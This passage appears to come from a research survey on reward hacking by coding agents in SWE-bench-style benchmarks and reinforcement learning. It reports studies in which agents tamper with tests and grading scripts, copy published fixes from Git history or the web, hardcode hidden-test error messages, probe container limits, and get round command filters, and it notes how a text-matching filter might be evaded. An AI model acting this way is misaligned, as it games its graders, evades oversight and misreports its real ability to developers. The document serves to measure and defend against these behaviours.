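- Five needed special privileges or changes to system folders.
- Four set a speed target.
- Three asked for a running process, such as a server.
- Two produced results outside any folder that the system could reasonably copy.

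The other eight tasks failed for reasons such as size limits or a reference solution that did not pass its own tests. Of the 22 excluded tasks, 21 came from Terminal Bench, where tasks often involve setting up a machine. Almost all DeepSWE tasks converted, because they result in changes to source code.

Five of the converted tasks could not be included in a comparison with the original graders because their original tests checked for things the copy did not preserve, such as a running server, software installed outside the task's folders, or a file's permission settings.

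Speed targets are a limitation of SplitBench's approach because it assumes that the agent's code controls everything in the container and so could falsify a timing. *Multi-step SWE* measures speed in a separate container. Its graders build the timing program themselves and confirm that the timed function is the one the library calls.

Separation changed the results very little on the remaining tasks. SplitBench and the original graders gave the same verdict in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile, and the original grader ran those files. In five others, the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 121 and 120 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 in two runs with SplitBench.

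Conversion costs money and introduces errors. The agents took just under two hours to convert a typical task, at a median cost of about $10. Converting 180 tasks cost about $3,000, an average of $17 each. At that rate, converting all 808,000 environments in SWE-Universe would cost more than $13 million. A reviewing agent found security problems in 67 of the conversions before approving them, but it missed two mistakes.

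### When the tests are the answer

Some tasks require the agent to write tests. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts 1,983 SWE-bench tasks so that the agent receives a bug report and the faulty code and must write tests that reproduce the bug. A submission succeeds if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty code and passes after the human fix, and none of its tests fails after the fix.

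| Submitted test for `is_adult` | Before the fix | After the fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert is_adult(18)` | Fails | Passes | Success |
| `assert is_adult(40)` | Passes | Passes | Does not reproduce the bug |
| `assert not is_adult(18)` | Passes | Fails | Wrong |

In this benchmark, a grader that restored the original test files would erase the agent's answer. Allowing only new tests would be too strict, since 28% of the human-written tests modify existing test functions.

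The answer and the fixed material have changed places. If T is the agent's set of tests, c₀ is the old code and c★ is the repaired code, the reward is

R = V(T, c₀, c★).

The grader now has to protect both versions of the code from the tests and keep the two runs separate. If the runs shared a folder, a test could leave a file there during the first run and fail or pass based on whether the file was already there, without checking for the bug. Running each version in a fresh copy of the folder prevents this.

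Writing tests also helps agents repair code. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write tests and kept only the proposed fixes that made one of those tests go from failing to passing. The fixes they kept were correct more than twice as often as the full set. An agent that could not create test files would lose this way of checking its work. A grader for repairs can preserve it by letting the agent write and run its own tests, then leaving those tests out of the copy of the repository used to determine the reward.

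## From editing tests to looking up the published fix

An agent can earn the reward without working out a repair, even if it leaves the tests, the grader and the log alone. The human fixes behind most repository tasks are usually public, and an agent that finds one can copy it.

Suppose the workspace for the `is_adult` task still contains the project's complete Git history. The agent runs `git log --all`, which lists the commits on every branch, and finds the message "Count eighteen-year-olds as adults" on a commit dated after the base commit. It runs `git show` on that later commit, sees that it changed `>` to `>=`, makes the same change and submits it.

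| | Agent edits the test | Agent copies the published fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does the submitted code fix the bug? | No | Yes |
| Reward with in-place grading | 1 | 1 |
| Reward with clean-copy grading and restored tests | 0 | 1 |
| What prevents it | Keeping the tests out of reach | Keeping the fix out of reach |

Clean-copy grading accepts the copied fix because the patch is correct. Changing the rest of the workspace while holding the source code fixed doesn't reveal the copying either, because the reward depends only on the code. The workspace affected the reward earlier, when the agent copied the fix from it. Detecting this requires removing the fix from everywhere the agent can look, then checking whether the same model still passes the same task under the same grader.

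Copying a fix from a later release is often sensible in ordinary work, but a training task represents bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Training that credits every command equally reinforces `git log --all` as strongly as the edit that repaired the function, even though that command can't find a fix for a new bug.

### Later commits left in the containers

Gui explains that resetting a cloned project to the base commit doesn't remove the fix. Git finds commits through references, which are named pointers such as branches and tags. A reset moves a reference but deletes no commits. Even if the builder also deletes the branches and tags, the later commits stay in Git's storage until a clean-up removes them, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones. An agent that knows the right commands can list commits that no reference points to.

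SWE-bench's containers had this fault. In 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on the project's GitHub page that agents could read future commits during a run. One agent, working on an old version of pytest, concluded that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix. The maintainers' code for hiding later history had missed some of it. They released corrected containers and said that few runs had used the leak, though they had made only a quick search.

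IQuest-Coder-V1, an openly released coding model, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, report that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated containers, and the model scored 76.2% when re-evaluated in the official environment.

A quarter of the correct answers would be about 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the score fell by only 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. Scores vary somewhat between runs, but the model could probably have solved most of the bugs whose fixes it copied. Machine Herald (2026), which publishes machine-written articles, reports the share as 24.4% of all rollouts instead of a quarter of the correct ones, which would make the gap slightly wider.

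Epoch AI prevents the leak in its own runs by removing all history after the original issue and blocking network access. Agents can still read the earlier history, which programmers often use to find out when a bug appeared.

### What the scores owe to lookups

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) measured how often agents look up fixes and how much their scores depend on it. The study came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An auditing model read 731 SWE-bench Pro rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest reasoning setting. The auditing model saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed.

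The auditor judged that 63% of the successful rollouts had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all rollouts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history, which was still there because Cursor's containers predated SWE-bench's correction. One agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and reference patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and hardcoded the error message they checked for.

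Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. Before the agent started, the scaffold deleted the Git history and made a new repository with a single commit, restoring the real history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The share of rollouts with a lookup greatly overstates how far the lookups inflated Opus's score. If 63% of its passes used a retrieved fix, those passes cover about 55% of all tasks. If Opus could not have solved any of those tasks alone, sealing the environment would have cut its score to about 32%. The score fell by only 14 points, which suggests that Opus could have fixed about three quarters of those bugs without help. This estimate is rough, because sealing the environment also cuts off documentation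 that an honest agent might read.

Comparisons between models can still be badly distorted. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages. For models with a reasoning setting, it uses the highest one that Cursor tested.

| Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
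| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 15 points and the sealed score by 6, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared when the agents could not look up fixes. The gap between the two scores did not grow in the same way across versions of OpenAI's models. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried more lookups when told not to stop working.

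Some agents searched for a fix because they had worked out that one existed. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program, but the copy installed in the container was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and began searching for the fix. MIRI describes a more elaborate case outside programming, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes deduced which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

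### New routes during training

These studies tested finished models, but successful lookups also earn reward in training.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B was trained by reinforcement learning in containers that still held the later commits. The developers found that the model tended to earn rewards by reading those commits, a behaviour they tracked by counting phrases such as "git log --all" in the rollouts. They then cleaned the containers they used for their own model and report that they checked repeatedly that it did not do the same.

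The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents finding many new ways to get the later commits, even after the developers had removed the usual branches, tags and links to remote repositories. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents reconnected the local repository to GitHub, cloned the project again, or downloaded its history with other tools.

The developers responded with a filter that blocks any agent command containing both a repository link and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and returns a message explaining what the agent did wrong. After reading rollouts by hand, they concluded that the filter had effectively eliminated the behaviour. But the filter matches text, so a script that assembled the address from pieces might get past it.

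An agent without network access can still find the solution on disk. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training on several kinds of agent task, gives examples from its early training and evaluation runs. In one, the agent had to write a missing part of a program and copied it from a folder of build products. In another, the agent found the missing code in a second source folder and then only had to fix some import errors. The developers removed the repository's later history, the build products, the installed copies of each target project and the duplicate folders. They also isolated and restored the test files, because blocking lookups doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with tests.

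*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents could reach hidden test files and answer files inside the container, as well as the full commit history. An agent that reads a hidden test, unlike one that reads the fix, still has to write code, but it can write code that satisfies only that test.

### The Qwen Team's training experiment

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team examined both lookups and tampering during training on tasks from SWE-Universe. They had already deleted commits made after each pull request and disabled the network wherever the solution didn't need it. An automated review then labelled the behaviours in a model called Qwen-Turbo's rollouts on these tasks, and the team compared the pass rate for each behaviour with the overall rate of 59.99%.

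| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −0.036 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −0.051 |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% | −0.113 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −0.112 |
| Writing a patch to suit the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −0.023 |
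| Retrieving a solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +0.054 |
| Looking for a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +0.010 |

Rollouts that tampered with tests passed less often than average, while those that retrieved a solution passed more often. The Qwen Team take this as a sign that their precautions had reduced the reward for exploiting known weaknesses in the environment, but not the reward for seeking out the answer.

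The table fits that reading but does not establish it, because its correlations, each between two yes-or-no facts, are very weak. On a scale from −1 to +1, the strongest is −0.113, which corresponds to only about 1.3% of the variation in whether rollouts passed.

Task difficulty could also produce the same pattern. If agents tamper mainly when they are stuck, tampering rollouts will come from harder tasks and fail more often, even if the tampering itself sometimes works. Published solutions may be easier to find for well-known bugs, which may also be easier to fix. Flawed tasks are another possible cause. In the Qwen Team's own data, tasks that a related model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. An agent has little chance of passing such tasks honestly and more reason to try something else.

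Researchers could remove most of this problem by comparing rollouts on the same task to see whether those that retrieved a solution passed more often than those that didn't.

The second part of the study was an intervention during training. A monitor checked each rollout's commands, network connections, Git operations, files and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that showed the merged change. When a rollout matched a high-risk pattern, the training procedure applied a token-level penalty to make that behaviour less likely.

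At intervals during training, the researchers sampled recent rollouts, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent read them for new tricks, and the researchers added recurring ones to the list. This addresses a problem seen in training Qwen3-Coder-Next, where the model found other routes after one was blocked.

The researchers compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. They called a pass "clean" if the rollout did not trigger the monitor and "hacked" if it did. The last column is the sum of clean and hacked passes.

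| Benchmark | Monitor in training? | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
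| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The monitor cut hacked passes from 28.57% to 0.56% and raised clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53%, while the total pass rate fell by almost eight points. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The training curves show that without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while clean passes fell sharply late in training.

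The 20-point rise in clean passes may overstate how much better the model became at fixing bugs, because a rollout that looks up a fix counts as a failure on the clean measure even if the model could have fixed the bug alone. Once training discourages the lookup, the same task can become a clean pass without any gain in skill. Cursor's results suggest that this happens often.

The monitor that penalized the model during training for matching a list of patterns is also used to measure the result, so a lookup that matches none of those patterns counts as clean. The model may have learned to stop looking up fixes, to look them up in ways the monitor missed, or some of each. The reviewing agent makes undetected lookups less likely but relies on another model's judgement. A better test would run both models in a sealed environment like Cursor's. If the monitored model repairs more bugs on its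 own, it should keep its lead when neither model can find a published fix.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) removed the later history from their containers, then varied network access and the prompt. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, running each model three times per task. In half of the conditions, they instructed the models to build the solution independently, without upstream code, future commits, remembered solutions or local caches. The table shows the range across the three models.

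| Prompt | Network | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with a shortcut's help | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On | 60.7–90.1% | 35.7–72.1% | 80.6–89.6% |
| Ordinary | Off | 58.7–91.0% | 15.2–26.3% | 71.2–76.9% |
| Work independently | On | 9.8–14.2% | 2.9–5.7% | 73.4–76.9% |
| Work independently | Off | 9.4–13.7% | 2.9–6.6% | 73.1–79.0% |

Turning off the network made shortcuts less successful but barely changed how often agents tried them. The added instruction made agents try them less often. Either measure alone brought the pass rates down to about the same level, which supports the view that lookups had inflated the original scores by roughly 7 to 13 points.

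The remaining successes without a network probably came largely from memory. Ludwig and colleagues count writing code recalled from the published project as a shortcut, and no container can prevent that. On the DeepSWE benchmark, where the tasks are original, agents had much less to recall or find. With the ordinary prompt and no network, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted a shortcut in 56.6% of runs and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in 73.5%, but none of these attempts succeeded.

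The rates come from a majority vote of three judges, which were the same models the researchers were testing. People who checked a sample agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes, but the sample covered only one of the models.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui looked more closely at what agents do when the answer is missing. While building training environments, he had noticed that agents searched the version history when they got stuck on difficult tasks. He chose 20 hard tasks from a private collection based on three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models each attempted every task three times.

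The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed all future commits and deleted leftover Git data. The workspace was also read-only, so agents could study the code and propose a repair but could not change any files. This ruled out test tampering and left searching as the behaviour to observe. Gui sorted the searches by how far they went beyond normal engineering:

- **Low severity:** looking for later commits on other branches, or trying to fetch the fix from the project's website.
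- **High severity:** searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch or tag points to.
- **Critical severity:** leaving the repository to search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the container.

He did not count a plain `git log --all`, which programmers run for many reasons, or code that a model remembered. His standard is therefore looser than NVIDIA's on memory and Xiaomi's on Git commands, so the three sets of results are not directly comparable.

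Nearly every model searched for the answer, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. In one run, while fixing a fault in the kernel's networking code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmarks often clone a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be in storage. It looked for later commits, tried the kernel's website, and searched the disk for a second copy of the source before going with its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash searched in another run because it remembered that FFmpeg had fixed the bug. When every attempt to download the fix failed, it worked one out from the code.

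Models searched mainly on the harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, reasoning that a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others when a task is at the edge of its ability. Seven of the eight models other than Claude searched on the LLVM task whose reward had a standard deviation of 1.025. Two searched on one with 0.698, and none did on a task with 0.642, which was to correct a malformed email address in a Linux file. But Gui had chosen all 20 tasks to be hard, and his tables combine each model's three runs, so they don't show whether a model searched once or every time.

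Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, did almost nothing suspicious. The only behaviour listed for it was checking installed packages in a task about a faulty build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem seen in earlier ones. Cursor's results contradict this, since the same version of Claude looked up the fix on the web in more than half of its rollouts. The model may search only when a search seems likely to succeed, or the difference may come from the prompt, the reasoning setting or the read-only workspace.

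### Whether training taught the habit

Gui argues that the searching is a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments with leaked answers. The best evidence is that agents kept using specialised commands even where the commands could not work, as if they had worked before. The argument also fits reports from Xiaomi and the Qwen Team, whose models found or refined such methods during reinforcement learning. But Gui's claim about the cause is an inference, because he observed only finished models and did not know what environments most of them had trained in.

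Models could have started looking up fixes without training in a leaky environment. Their training text includes many examples of programmers searching a project's history or checking whether a newer version fixes a bug. A capable model might also think of searching on the spot, as the agent with the newer copy of jq seems to have done. The effect of NVIDIA's instruction suggests that many agents treat lookups as allowed until someone forbids them. All of these explanations are consistent with agents searching more on harder tasks.

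An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same grader, but include the later commits in only one copy's containers. They would then test both copies and the original model on new repositories with no fix to find. If leaked answers teach the habit of searching for a fix, the copy trained with the later commits should search much more than the other two models. If both trained copies search more than the original, reinforcement learning on hard tasks may be enough to teach the habit. If all three search equally often, the habit came from earlier training.

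Xiaomi's experiment with Qwen3-32B covers the first of these copies, but Xiaomi did not report a matching run in clean containers. Its count of Git commands would also need to exclude the plain `git log --all`, which Gui treats as honest work.
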